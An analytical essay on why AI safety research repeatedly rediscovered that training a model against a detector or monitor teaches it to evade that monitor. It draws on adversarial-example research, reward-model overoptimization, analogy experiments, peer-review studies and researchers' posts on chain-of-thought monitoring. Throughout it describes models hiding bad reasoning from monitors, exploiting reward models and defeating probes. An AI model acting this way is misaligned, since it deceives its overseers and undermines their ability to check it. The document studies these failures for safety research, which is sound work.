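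AI safety had no conference of its own as late as 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), but workshops and panels on it were a regular part of NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Researchers from all three subfields could therefore have met at the same events, but they may not have, given the size of the conferences. NeurIPS alone contributed 15,407 papers to Roytburg and Miller's collection, while the collection's one conference devoted to secure and trustworthy machine learning contributed 130.

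Much of the discussion about monitors takes place outside conference proceedings. Baker and colleagues' paper, which OpenAI published on its own website, cites posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on catching deceptive models, and Gao and colleagues also cite an Alignment Forum post. A security researcher who read only conference proceedings would miss these posts. Alignment researchers had easier access to work on adversarial examples, most of which was freely available in the usual academic format. Differences in where people publish therefore explain why security researchers missed alignment work better than they explain the reverse. They explain less well why alignment researchers had to relearn that training against a detector teaches evasion, since that lesson was in the work they could easily read.

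### Attempts to carry the lesson across

Several researchers tried to explain to people in alignment what work on adversarial examples meant for them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which AI operates. Its alignment section describes one neural network that scores outcomes and another that optimizes for that score. The second network has an incentive to exploit errors in the first, much as an attacker does with an adversarial example. The paper therefore recommends making learned reward functions robust to adversaries and testing them regularly for loopholes.

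This clearly states what adversarial examples and overoptimization have in common, and it appeared a year before Gao and colleagues' measurements. Schulman co-authored both papers, so in this case the subfields were connected directly through a researcher who worked on the problem.

The roadmap nearly states the lesson about monitors. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hide its behavior from monitors, citing simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" during observation. They add that after developers train away a hazardous capability, it may be hard to tell whether it is gone or "merely obfuscated". But they also propose better monitoring as part of the solution to reward exploitation, without warning that a monitor becomes another exploitable proxy once its score is used in training. Someone who followed their advice might have built a monitor to catch reward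 hacking and then trained against it as a natural next step.

Carlini later addressed alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that they weren't his usual audience and that, as a computer security person, he probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room. This suggests some social distance, though he had co-written the roadmap years before.

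Carlini offered his own field as a warning, because it had published about nine thousand papers in ten years and made little progress on one simple problem. He demonstrated an attack on a defense from a leading security conference. The defended classifier appeared to be about 100% accurate under its inventors' own attack, but accuracy fell to 5% after Carlini changed one character in the attack code. He also showed that the best results on a standard set of images had leveled off after 2020, so the failures weren't limited to weak papers.

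Carlini thought alignment researchers would have a harder time. Anyone can say whether a classifier has labeled a cat correctly, but it is difficult to define mathematically what counts as giving dangerous instructions. In reply to a question from Gleave, he said defending a model that reads text might be easier than defending one that reads images, because there are fewer possible inputs. But he could tell within two days whether a defense for images worked, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model. He advised the audience to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples, and to "please learn from our mistakes".

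That advice is only partly about training against detectors. Carlini was mainly concerned with people who try to make a model misbehave and with researchers who overestimate their defenses. He argued that studying an adversary also helps with accidental failures, since a model is unlikely to fail by accident in a way that a determined attacker can't produce. But a listener could have accepted all of this and still thought it safe to use a monitor as a reward in a training run with no attacker.

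*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which Gleave helped write for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies the idea directly to training. It distinguishes a main AI system from the helper systems that developers use to train or check it, and assumes that all of them can be fooled. It then rates several approaches by whether the main system would be able to exploit its helper and would have an incentive to do so. The ratings are the writers' own judgments:

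| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human overseers | Medium | High | High |
| Learning by imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tools that audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

When the helper supplies the training signal, the main system has a strong incentive to exploit the helper's mistakes, because doing so raises its reward. An auditing tool creates no such direct incentive, but according to the post, some pressure can still arise indirectly. A company that has spent a lot on a model is unlikely to abandon it after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, and each attempt gives the model another chance to pass the check for the wrong reason.

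The post supports this with a 2017 result by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, who found that classifiers trained against small adversarial changes could learn to defeat the usual attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. The post warns that training a model to look good to an interpretability tool could likewise make it look better without being better. It thus used research on adversarial examples to predict evasion against probes two years before Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

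*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also says that alignment researchers had paid little attention to adversarial examples because people in AI safety often assumed the problem would disappear as systems became more capable. To cast doubt on this assumption, the paper describes an attack on the Go program KataGo. The adversary took less than 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo had, and it won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human. If the paper is right about the assumption, many researchers had heard of adversarial examples but expected not to need the lesson, and more contact with security researchers would have helped only if it had changed that expectation.

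The writers anticipate the objection "We already knew this". They concede that people had extensively discussed many of the individual problems, including reward hacking and the exploitation of interpretability tools, and say their main contribution is to bring them into one framework. This is evidence against the subfields being strongly isolated by 2023, at least among readers of alignment research. It also suggests that few people who knew about the problems separately had come to treat them as one.

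The post recommends preventing the main system from querying helpers that developers don't need for training, such as interpretability tools, and keeping those helpers' results out of training. In 2025, Gleave and Cundy tested what happens when a developer uses such a tool in training.

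## Psychology experiments: why a shared structure is hard to see

By 2023, alignment researchers had discussed reward hacking, adversarial examples and the exploitation of interpretability tools at length, but few treated them as one problem. Psychologists can produce a similar situation in a laboratory in under an hour. People who know one case well often don't think of it when they meet another with the same structure but different details.

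### The general and the tumor

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak gave students a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumor, and doctors can't operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet. This occurred to 8% of the students who read nothing beforehand.

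Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. He divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all arrive at the same time. Among students who read this story and knew it might help, 76% found the answer to the medical problem.

In a later experiment, students memorized the general's story and two unrelated ones for what they took to be a memory test. After a short break, they tried the medical problem. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, but not which story or what principle to look for. Of those 12, 11 solved the problem. Of the 15 students who weren't told this, 3 solved it, and 2 of those 3 gave incomplete answers and hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story about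 equally well, so the students who weren't told had the information they needed but mostly did not use it.

Gick and Holyoak also tried giving students the story after they had spent ten minutes on the medical problem. This helped no more than giving them the story first. A researcher who is stuck on a problem may therefore come across a relevant paper and fail to see that it applies.

### What helps people notice

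In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that adding a statement or diagram of the general principle to a single story did little good. But students who read two stories and described how they were alike often worked out the common structure for themselves, and the same statements and diagrams were very useful when added to two stories. FORRT's record of attempts to replicate the study, also titled *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, lists one, which confirmed that a statement of the principle helps people who have two stories. Chen, Yanowitz and Daehler (1995) also note that an abstract principle alone often fails to help people solve a new problem.

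Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, then asked whether students had to compare two stories or only read them. The table combines their results for two or three examples with the 1980 results for one story or none.

| What students read first | Delay before the medical problem | Solved it without a hint | Solved it in total, including after a hint |
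|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 8% | Not applicable |
| The general's story and two unrelated ones | A few minutes | 20% | 92%, in a separate group |
| The general's story alone | A few minutes | 41% | 76% |
| Two similar stories, not compared | None | 16% | 74% |
| Two similar stories, compared | None | 47% | 68% |
| Two similar stories, compared | 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| Two similar stories, compared | One week | 7% | 47% |
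| Three similar examples, compared with pointed questions | One week | 74% | 91% |

With no delay, comparing two stories nearly tripled the share of students who solved the problem without a hint, but made little difference after they got a hint. Comparison seems to help people notice that a case is relevant more than it helps them apply it.

The benefit disappeared when students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for another experiment before they saw the problem. Waiting a week was hardly any worse. Catrambone and Holyoak conclude that the main obstacle is the change of context rather than the passage of time, though they concede the two are hard to separate.

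The instructions for comparing the stories were also vague. Asked only how the stories were alike, students often wrote down irrelevant similarities, such as a hero who saves the day. Someone who compared adversarial examples with reward hacking this loosely might conclude that neural networks are brittle, which is true but doesn't predict what will happen to a monitor. In the last experiment, the pointed questions asked about each story's goal, obstacle and method, and why it mattered that the soldiers all arrived at the same time. That experiment had only 23 students, and its design can't show whether the questions or the third example helped more.

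The wording of the new problem mattered too. In one version, Catrambone and Holyoak replaced a phrase about a "sustained large dose" of rays with one about rays reaching the tumor "all at once". After a delay, 40% of the students who had identified part of the common structure solved this version without a hint, compared with 6% of those who hadn't. The new version also used "intensity" instead of "dosage", but an unpublished follow-up found that the mention of simultaneous arrival made the difference. This suggests that giving two subfields the same word would help less than describing the same structural feature in both.

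These results extend beyond puzzles about rays. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, found that people learning to negotiate benefited much more from comparing two cases than from studying them separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to help learners apply a structure to new cases.

### Recalling a match and judging one

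Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, investigated why people so rarely recall the right case. Students read 32 short stories, and about a week later they read new ones and wrote down any old story they were reminded of. In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

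One new story had the same plot with different characters. A country attacked by a neighbor with badly aimed missiles offers to sell the neighbor its advanced computers, and the neighbor promises peace. Another story had similar characters and events but a different plot. An eagle gives a hunter feathers in return for a promise, and he then kills her with a crossbow bolt fitted with those feathers.

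Stories with similar characters and events reminded students of the original 78% of the time, compared with 44% for stories with the same plot. The gap was wider in two further experiments, at 53% against 12% and 52% against 7%. Yet students said they could draw conclusions about one story from the other better when the two shared a plot, and their ratings in the first experiment averaged 4.4 out of 5 against 2.8. They were therefore mostly reminded of stories that they themselves considered poor matches. A fourth experiment showed that they had taken in the plots, since they could pick out the story with the same plot when they had to choose between stories.

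An altered picture, a flattering answer and a clean reasoning trace are as different on the surface as hawks and computers. The picture looks normal to a person, the answer gets a high score from a reward model, and the trace is a page of sensible-looking steps. Only the picture involves an attacker. But all three came from a search for a better score that had no access to the property the score was meant to measure. If researchers' memories work like the students', someone designing a monitor for reasoning text will mainly think of other work on reasoning text.

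Baker and colleagues' emphasis on process supervision fits this, since process supervision also concerns reasoning steps. But process supervision was relevant in its own right, so the emphasis is only weak evidence of how they recalled earlier work.

### Experts and novices

Researchers know far more about their subject than the students knew about fortresses, and expertise changes what people notice. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates, who had just finished a semester of mechanics, grouped problems by the objects involved, such as rotating disks or blocks on slopes. The doctoral students grouped them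 by the law that governed the solution, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law, even when the objects and equations looked different.

Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the governing law varied separately. One novice labeled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because their text mentioned energy, although solving them required conservation of momentum. People can make the same kind of mistake with Goodhart's law, applying it wherever someone mentions a metric and overlooking it where nobody does. A fourth-year undergraduate grouped the problems by law but then subdivided them by object, for example by separating force problems with springs from other force problems. AI safety researchers did something similar when they studied overoptimization of reward models and obfuscation under monitors as separate topics.

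The study had only eight people in each group, too few to show how common either way of sorting is. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh later gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each to see how expertise varies among students at the same stage. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that novices could use principles and that surface similarity still clearly harmed experts' performance.

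Physics students also get a lot of practice recognizing which law applies, whereas an expert on image classifiers may never have practiced recognizing when an optimizer receives only a detector's score. The study by Chi and colleagues therefore gives little reason to expect that expertise in one AI safety subfield will help a researcher see what that subfield has in common with another.

### Analogies in working laboratories

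The problems in psychology experiments are rarely ones people face at work, so Kevin Dunbar studied how scientists use analogies in practice. *How scientists think* describes the year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories, recording their weekly meetings. The scientists used 99 analogies across 16 of these meetings. Dunbar counted only comparisons that explained something or carried a feature over from one case to another, and excluded passing remarks that two things were alike.

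Most of the analogies came from closely related subjects. One scientist compared how HIV behaves in the body with a version the laboratory wanted to build in a test tube. Another compared Ebola with herpes to explain why Ebola was the better virus for studying a particular question. The blog post *how real science labs work* (2014) repeats Dunbar's advice that scientists should make "local and regional" analogies when they run into problems.

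When a biologist's experiment fails, the best place to look for an explanation is usually another experiment on the same virus. Looking first at similar work would likewise lead a researcher on reasoning monitors to other language-model experiments before papers on spam filters. This habit usually saves time, but it makes the researcher less likely to find a lesson from a distant subfield.

The distance between AI safety subfields is debatable. Image classifiers and language models are both neural networks, so comparing them is more like comparing Ebola with herpes than armies with rays. On that view, working scientists should connect them fairly easily.

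*The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* (Dunbar and Blanchette, 2001) gives another reason to doubt that the results with students carry over. The scientists it observed often based their analogies on structure, unlike participants in many experiments on reminding. In later controlled experiments, people used structure more when they had to come up with analogies themselves and when the scenarios were complex. A researcher who deliberately asks what else resembles a new training method may therefore do much better than one who waits for something to come to mind.

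### What the explanation predicts for detectors

If subfields kept relearning the lesson because the shared structure was hard to see, a specific reminder should have worked better than a general slogan. Strathern's sentence about measures and targets is an abstract principle without examples, and that kind of aid did little for students who had only one story. For a specific reminder, someone could remind an engineer who is about to put a monitor in the reward that classifiers trained against an attack had learned to defeat that attack without becoming robust, and that the model might learn to defeat the monitor in the same way.

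An experimenter could easily test this by showing engineers a plan for training against a monitor, along with one of three things: the slogan, a paper on adversarial training, or the same paper with a note that it bears on the plan. All of them would then be asked what might go wrong. If the explanation is right, the note should make a large difference, and engineers who had compared two earlier cases should need it least.

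One real case fits the prediction about comparison. The 2023 FAR.AI post compared several uses of helper systems and, through that comparison, anticipated evasion against interpretability tools. But Gleave, who co-wrote the post, already worked on adversarial attacks, so the writers may have had the insight before they made the comparison.

If this explanation is right, the connection should also seem obvious once someone points it out, because students rated structural matches highly when they saw both stories together. The FAR.AI writers expected the objection "We already knew this", which could come equally from people who had only just seen the connection or from people who had known it for years. The objection is therefore not evidence for either this explanation or the rival one, that researchers knew the lesson and ignored it.

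Some failures do not fit this explanation at all. Researchers proposed one weak defense after another against altered pictures, even though the earlier failures involved the same kinds of picture, classifier and attack. The earlier cases resembled the new ones in both surface details and structure, so they should have come to mind easily.

Analogies can also mislead. In one version of the military story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read it proposed some form of operation on the patient, which the problem ruled out. In another version, the general divides his troops to stage a parade, so the same solution serves a different purpose. After reading that version, 49% of students solved the medical problem, compared with 76% after the original story. Adversarial examples are only a partial match for a model in training, because the model may have an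 honest option. Someone who hesitated to apply the lesson may have noticed this difference rather than simply missed the similarity.

### From students to research fields

The experimental groups were small, some with only 12 or 15 people, and much of the evidence comes from one medical problem. Gick and Holyoak themselves warned against generalizing from a single problem and a few stories. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, but it is less certain how far the effect applies to research. Students had minutes to think and had reason to think that the story and the problem belonged to separate experiments. Researchers have years, but they also face longer delays and larger changes of context than the ones that caused most of the students to fail.

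Having colleagues makes a bigger difference. Suppose each person on a team has a 7% chance of making the connection unprompted, the rate at which students solved the problem a week after comparing two stories. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one person makes it is about 52% on a team of 10 (1 − 0.93¹⁰) and 95% on a team of 40. The real probabilities are probably lower, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Even so, the difficulty of seeing a shared structure is a much better explanation for an individual missing a connection than for a whole field missing it.

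Some people in AI safety did see the shared structure, as the 2021 roadmap and the 2022 work on overoptimization show. An insight can fail to spread because the person who had it didn't think it worth mentioning, or because others doubted that it applied. The experiments don't help much to decide between these explanations, because they tested students who solved the problem individually. Search tools are of limited help in finding work with the same structure, because a keyword search matches only words.

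Asking researchers what they noticed at the time can be unreliable. Dunbar found that scientists often could not remember the steps that led them to an idea, so he relied on recordings of their meetings, which were more accurate than interviews, laboratory notebooks or published papers.

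## Studies of peer review: whether rewards for novelty encourage rediscovery

Most conferences and journals rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a submission and recommend whether to publish it. If reviewers reward novelty, an author who shows a known effect in a new setting gains more by presenting it as a new finding than by writing that another subfield found it years ago. The author may play down a precedent they know about, or may have no reason to look for one.

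The strength of this incentive depends on what reviewers know. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they accept 40% of papers that call the effect new when they don't know the precedent, 10% of such papers when they do, and 25% of papers that present the same experiment as a test of an old result. Calling the effect new then raises the chance of acceptance if reviewers are less than 50% likely to know the precedent. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates. Reviewers usually come from the author's own subfield, so rewards for novelty would do the most harm where communities are already separate.

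### Novelty in machine-learning papers

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied what influential authors present as valuable about their work. They went sentence by sentence through the main sections of the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Authors emphasized performance in 96% of the papers, building on past work in 88%, and novelty in 77%.

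Birhane and colleagues note that authors mention past work partly to support their claims of novelty, though those figures don't suggest that authors hide their predecessors. Very few authors promoted a paper as a synthesis or as the application of an existing method to a new domain, and they rarely criticized other papers explicitly. One typical claim of novelty was that "this is the first attack algorithm proposed for this threat model" (a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do). Anyone who changes the assumptions can truthfully make such a claim, even if the underlying effect is old.

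The sample contains only accepted, highly cited conference papers, so it can't show whether novelty helped them get accepted. The findings do fit with later work on a wider range of subjects. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists novelty among ten values that recurred in a sample of 100 abstracts.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) claim more directly, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, that peer review in machine learning "places a premium on technical novelty". They suspect that this is why authors combine several changes to a system without testing which one helped. In one case they describe, researchers found that a series of published improvements, credited to complex new network designs, had come from better tuning. When the designs were tuned equally well, one hardly modified since 1997 did best.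 Lipton also recalls an experienced colleague telling him, early in his PhD, that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not defending the system.

Lipton and Steinhardt call their account of the causes speculative. They drew their examples mainly from their own work and that of established researchers, to spare junior ones, so their essay can't show how common the problem is. Rewards for *technical* novelty also don't give authors the incentive that would explain rediscovery, which is to conceal that evasion is an old problem. They give authors a reason to add a new kind of probe, because reviewers who want a new technique will be unimpressed by a paper whose only message is that models can evade monitors, whether or not they think the message is new.

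### Grant proposals and journal manuscripts

The best measurements of how reviewers respond to novelty come from medicine, biology and physics, and at first sight they disagree.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, redesigned a real competition for research grants at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A librarian gave each proposal standard keywords. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never occurred together in PubMed, a large database of life-science papers.

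Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Scores rose a little with novelty at low levels, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. A straight-line fit, which misses this curve, drops by 2.7 points between the least and the most novel proposal. Boudreau and colleagues could randomize which evaluators scored a proposal but not how novel it was, so this result depends on statistical controls, which they had for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. They could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse.

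Random assignment does support another finding by Boudreau and colleagues, that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest evaluator scored a proposal about one point lower than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more faults. If a forgotten precedent counts as a fault, an author would do better with reviewers who have never worked in the subfield it comes from.

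Journals seem more favorable to novelty. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analyzed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences. They called a manuscript novel if its reference list included pairs of journals that other papers seldom cite together, and conventional if the typical pair in the list was common. A manuscript could be both if a few unusual pairs appeared in an otherwise ordinary list.

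The journals accepted 32% of the manuscripts on average. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. Editors favored novelty more than reviewers did. At *Cell*, among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 points more often than the least novel. The data leave out about half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected, because nobody could match them to a published version.

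Karim Lakhani worked on both studies, so the difference is unlikely to come from rival groups of researchers. Teplitskiy and colleagues favor an explanation by Gross and Bergstrom, in which reviewers have justified doubts about surprising ideas. Researchers can use results to overcome those doubts when they submit a finished paper, but not when they apply for a grant. This is plausible, but the two studies also define novelty differently, and neither definition quite matches the one relevant to the incentive explanation.

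| Study | What counts as novel | A rediscovery that cites only its own subfield | A paper that connects two subfields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | Authors emphasize that something is new | Novel | Novel if the authors emphasize the connection |
| Lipton and Steinhardt | A new technique | Novel only if it adds a technique | Novel only if it adds a technique |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Keywords that nobody had combined before | Novel if the setting is new | Probably novel |
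| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Journals that papers seldom cite together | Not novel | Novel |

Under this explanation, authors gain by *claiming* novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues instead measured unusual combinations of sources, which a paper gets by citing a distant subfield. If machine-learning conferences behaved like these journals, the ideal paper on monitors would cite mostly other work on monitors and add a few references to adversarial examples. An author who left those references out would lose an advantage.

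One of their results does point the other way. Manuscripts that drew on many different journals, relative to the length of their reference lists, did somewhat worse, although this was clear only at *Cell Reports*. None of the data come from machine learning, where conferences matter more than journals. It would be more informative to send machine-learning reviewers the same manuscript with two introductions, one presenting the effect as new and the other naming the older result.

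### Papers that broke defenses

Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award at ICML in 2018 for exposing obfuscated gradients in recent defenses against adversarial examples, even though researchers already knew a good deal about gradient masking. The award suggests that reviewers don't always punish authors for saying that a new method shares an old weakness. But the paper also contributed new attack techniques, so it would have satisfied a reviewer who cared only about technical novelty.

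Gao and colleagues were also open about Goodhart's law and adversarial robustness, and ICML still accepted their paper, which added measurements. Birhane and colleagues' critique won a distinguished paper award at FAccT 2022, AIhub reported, but FAccT is a conference on fairness and accountability, where criticism of machine learning is normal.

Prizes show only the critiques that succeeded. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that critical papers sometimes win awards, but argue that they are often harder to publish, because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized and a few have ties to it. They acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal. In one case, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He described this on Twitter but never wrote a paper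 about it, because he thought the field would not value one.

Another of the position paper's cases fits the incentive explanation better than anything in the citation studies. An ICML 2023 outstanding paper presented a new method for training without choosing a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Francesco Orabona objected that its core contribution was eight years old and that similar algorithms already had stronger guarantees. If he is right, the conference rewarded a rediscovery. But Orabona co-wrote the position paper, so he is not a neutral source, and nothing in the case shows that the prizewinners knew of the earlier work.

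Rewards for breaking defenses can also encourage repetition. Researchers can publish a paper each time they break a new defense, but only one or two papers on the general warning that such defenses tend to fail.

### Work that needed no reviewer

Much of the research on monitors first appeared on forums and company websites, where authors can publish without a reviewer's approval. Even there, authors differed in how they treated earlier work. OpenAI's researchers left out the research on adversarial examples, while FAR.AI's acknowledged that many of the problems they described were familiar.

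People other than reviewers also reward novelty. Lipton and Steinhardt mention journalists and investors, and a company may get more attention for a discovery than for a confirmation. Schaeffer and colleagues worry that debates on social media depend on how many followers someone has. Research on peer review can't show how strong these other incentives are.

Timing is a bigger problem for the explanation, because rewards for novelty affect how researchers describe an experiment after running it. They give an engineer about to train against a monitor no reason to expect honesty rather than evasion. At most, they could make the next engineer less likely to learn of the precedent, because the papers that engineer reads don't mention it.

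### Repetition as replication

Even a researcher who knew all the earlier results would have had good reasons to run the later experiments. An analogy with altered pictures suggests that a model may learn to evade a probe, but developers need experiments to learn how accurate the probe has to be, or how long the benefit of a penalty on reasoning text will last.

Schaeffer and colleagues give an example of generalizing without such tests. Several prominent papers predicted that generative models would degrade quickly as they learned from the output of earlier models. The experiments behind this prediction trained each new model only on output from the most recent one. When other researchers, including Schaeffer and some of his co-authors, trained on a more realistic mixture of real and generated data, the models degraded little or not at all. The original experiments were correct, but the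 prediction depended on a condition that few people had questioned.

Repeating a study can also reveal mistakes in results that others build on. Gao and colleagues used a formula from an earlier OpenAI paper to calculate how far best-of-n sampling moves a model from its starting point. Later work showed that the formula gives only a loose upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether this changes the findings on overoptimization. Quality would still rise and then fall as the number of answers grows, since that doesn't depend on the formula, but the fitted curve might look different.

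For an experiment to work as a replication, researchers have to name the older claim and say what result would count against it. If they present the same data as a discovery, only readers who already know the earlier work can make the comparison. So the value of replication is a reason to repeat experiments, but not to leave out the earlier work.

The organizers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a program for checking published results, have come to a similar view after eight editions. In *MLRC 2026*, a post on the NeurIPS blog, they write that the most insightful submissions tested a paper's claims in new settings and looked for their limits, and that "the ML community's standard metric of novelty" does not easily reward this kind of work. They have an interest in promoting their program, but this is a frank admission for a leading conference's blog.

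### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and similar conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing standards and links from each critique to the paper it criticizes. Journals can publish corrections and force retractions, but the largest machine-learning conferences generally leave both to the authors. The proposal has a precedent in the separate track NeurIPS set up for datasets and benchmarks because its usual criteria suited them poorly.

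The track would help less with forgotten precedents than its name suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues would have it reject any submission that only challenges attribution, which would rule out a paper showing only that security researchers had found the effect in 2013. A paper showing that the older result predicts how a new monitor will fail would have a much better chance, because it would bear on the central claim about the monitor.

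Because refutations can also be wrong, Schaeffer and colleagues would invite researchers whose paper is criticized to take part in the review. They give an example from research on adversarial examples. Critics of a defense called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" first claimed that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Others may object that conferences already accept important critiques, or that a special track would attract petty and hostile ones.

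Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025. NeurIPS's changes for 2026 cover only part of it. The reproducibility challenge became an official track, which NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as an experiment. In its main track, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors label a submission "Negative Results", but sets a high bar for originality in that category. A careful demonstration that an old failure has recurred might not be original enough.

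The NeurIPS 2026 reproducibility track accepts only papers that have first been accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that already invites reproducibility studies. Authors present these papers at the conference, but the papers don't appear in its proceedings. Submissions may test claims in new settings, as long as a top conference or journal published the original paper in 2025 or later. This date limit excludes a study of whether the 2018 results on obfuscated gradients, or Gao and colleagues' curves, also hold for monitors of reasoning text.

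## Researchers' own statements: why knowing Goodhart's law did not settle the question

Reference lists, puzzles about tumors, and acceptance rates are only indirect evidence of what AI safety researchers knew. Many of them also argue in public, in dated posts and comments, so readers can see who had encountered the warning before the experiments and how they responded to it.

### The warnings in order

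In 2018 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and his colleagues proposed, in an article called "Building Blocks of Interpretability", that people could give a model feedback on how it reached a decision as well as on the decision itself, but warned in parentheses that this might lead to "the model fooling us". Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, quotes the passage and reports that Olah ranked such feedback third among four ways interpretability could make AI safer. He ranked auditing first, in which developers inspect a finished model and discard it if they find something wrong. A tool that has already shaped a model in training is less useful for auditing it afterwards. Hubinger mentions the risk that a model might only look transparent, but weighs it against the "huge benefit" of steering training away from models that nobody can interpret.

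Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the warning its best-known form in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The 27th item includes the line "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Just before that line, he makes the more guarded claim that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts optimizes partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

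Two months later, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their reactions to each item on the list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They recorded three comments on the 27th item. One person agreed and called it an "important point to be careful about". Another mostly agreed but found it misleading, because Yudkowsky wrote as if training would definitely produce the deceptive model, when it was unclear which model would result. A third was unsure "how much it's an issue in practice". The team did not list the point among those it most agreed with or among the most controversial. As possible future work, it suggested measuring how much this kind of selection happens as systems become more capable.

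In August 2022, safety researchers at a leading laboratory had read the warning and found it plausible, but they lacked the measurement they needed to judge how much to worry. OpenAI published such a measurement for reasoning text about two and a half years later. Gleave's warning about interpretability tools came in between, in 2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, dates his own warnings to 2023. He says people had "long speculated" in internal discussions, since that year and probably earlier, that training bad thoughts out of a model's chain of thought would produce hidden bad thoughts. He had argued for leaving the chain of thought alone. When OpenAI's paper appeared, he was pleased that someone had finally run the experiment, and more pleased that the company included a strong recommendation.

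The warning got its popular name in March 2025, just after that paper. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a model that produces an output X by some method M, and a technique T that lets people see what M is. He writes, "You train on [X]. Only [X]". He forbids training on M or T because developers use T to find out that a model is misbehaving. The result did not change his mind much, since he had "already assumed roughly this result". He also quotes a June 8, 2022 comment by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who disagreed with plenty of Yudkowsky's list but called it "important and well worth reading".

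### Why a general law gave no verdict

Yudkowsky wrote "partially" without giving the number a developer needs. The post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* supposes that training makes a model more aligned by some amount x and makes it appear more aligned by a larger amount, y. A developer who knows Goodhart's law can expect this gap, but can't work out from the law whether x is large enough to be worth having, or how much harm the gap will do to someone who knows about it.

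Goodhart's law applies to all training, not only training against monitors, because all training uses proxies. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes the proxies in common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is whether an answer looks good to a rater. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, it is a language model's judgment of the answer against written principles. Even training a model to imitate good examples relies on someone's opinion that the examples are good. If Goodhart's law were a sufficient reason not to train on a measure, it would rule out all training. Anyone who builds language models already accepts this risk, so they need a further reason to treat monitors differently.

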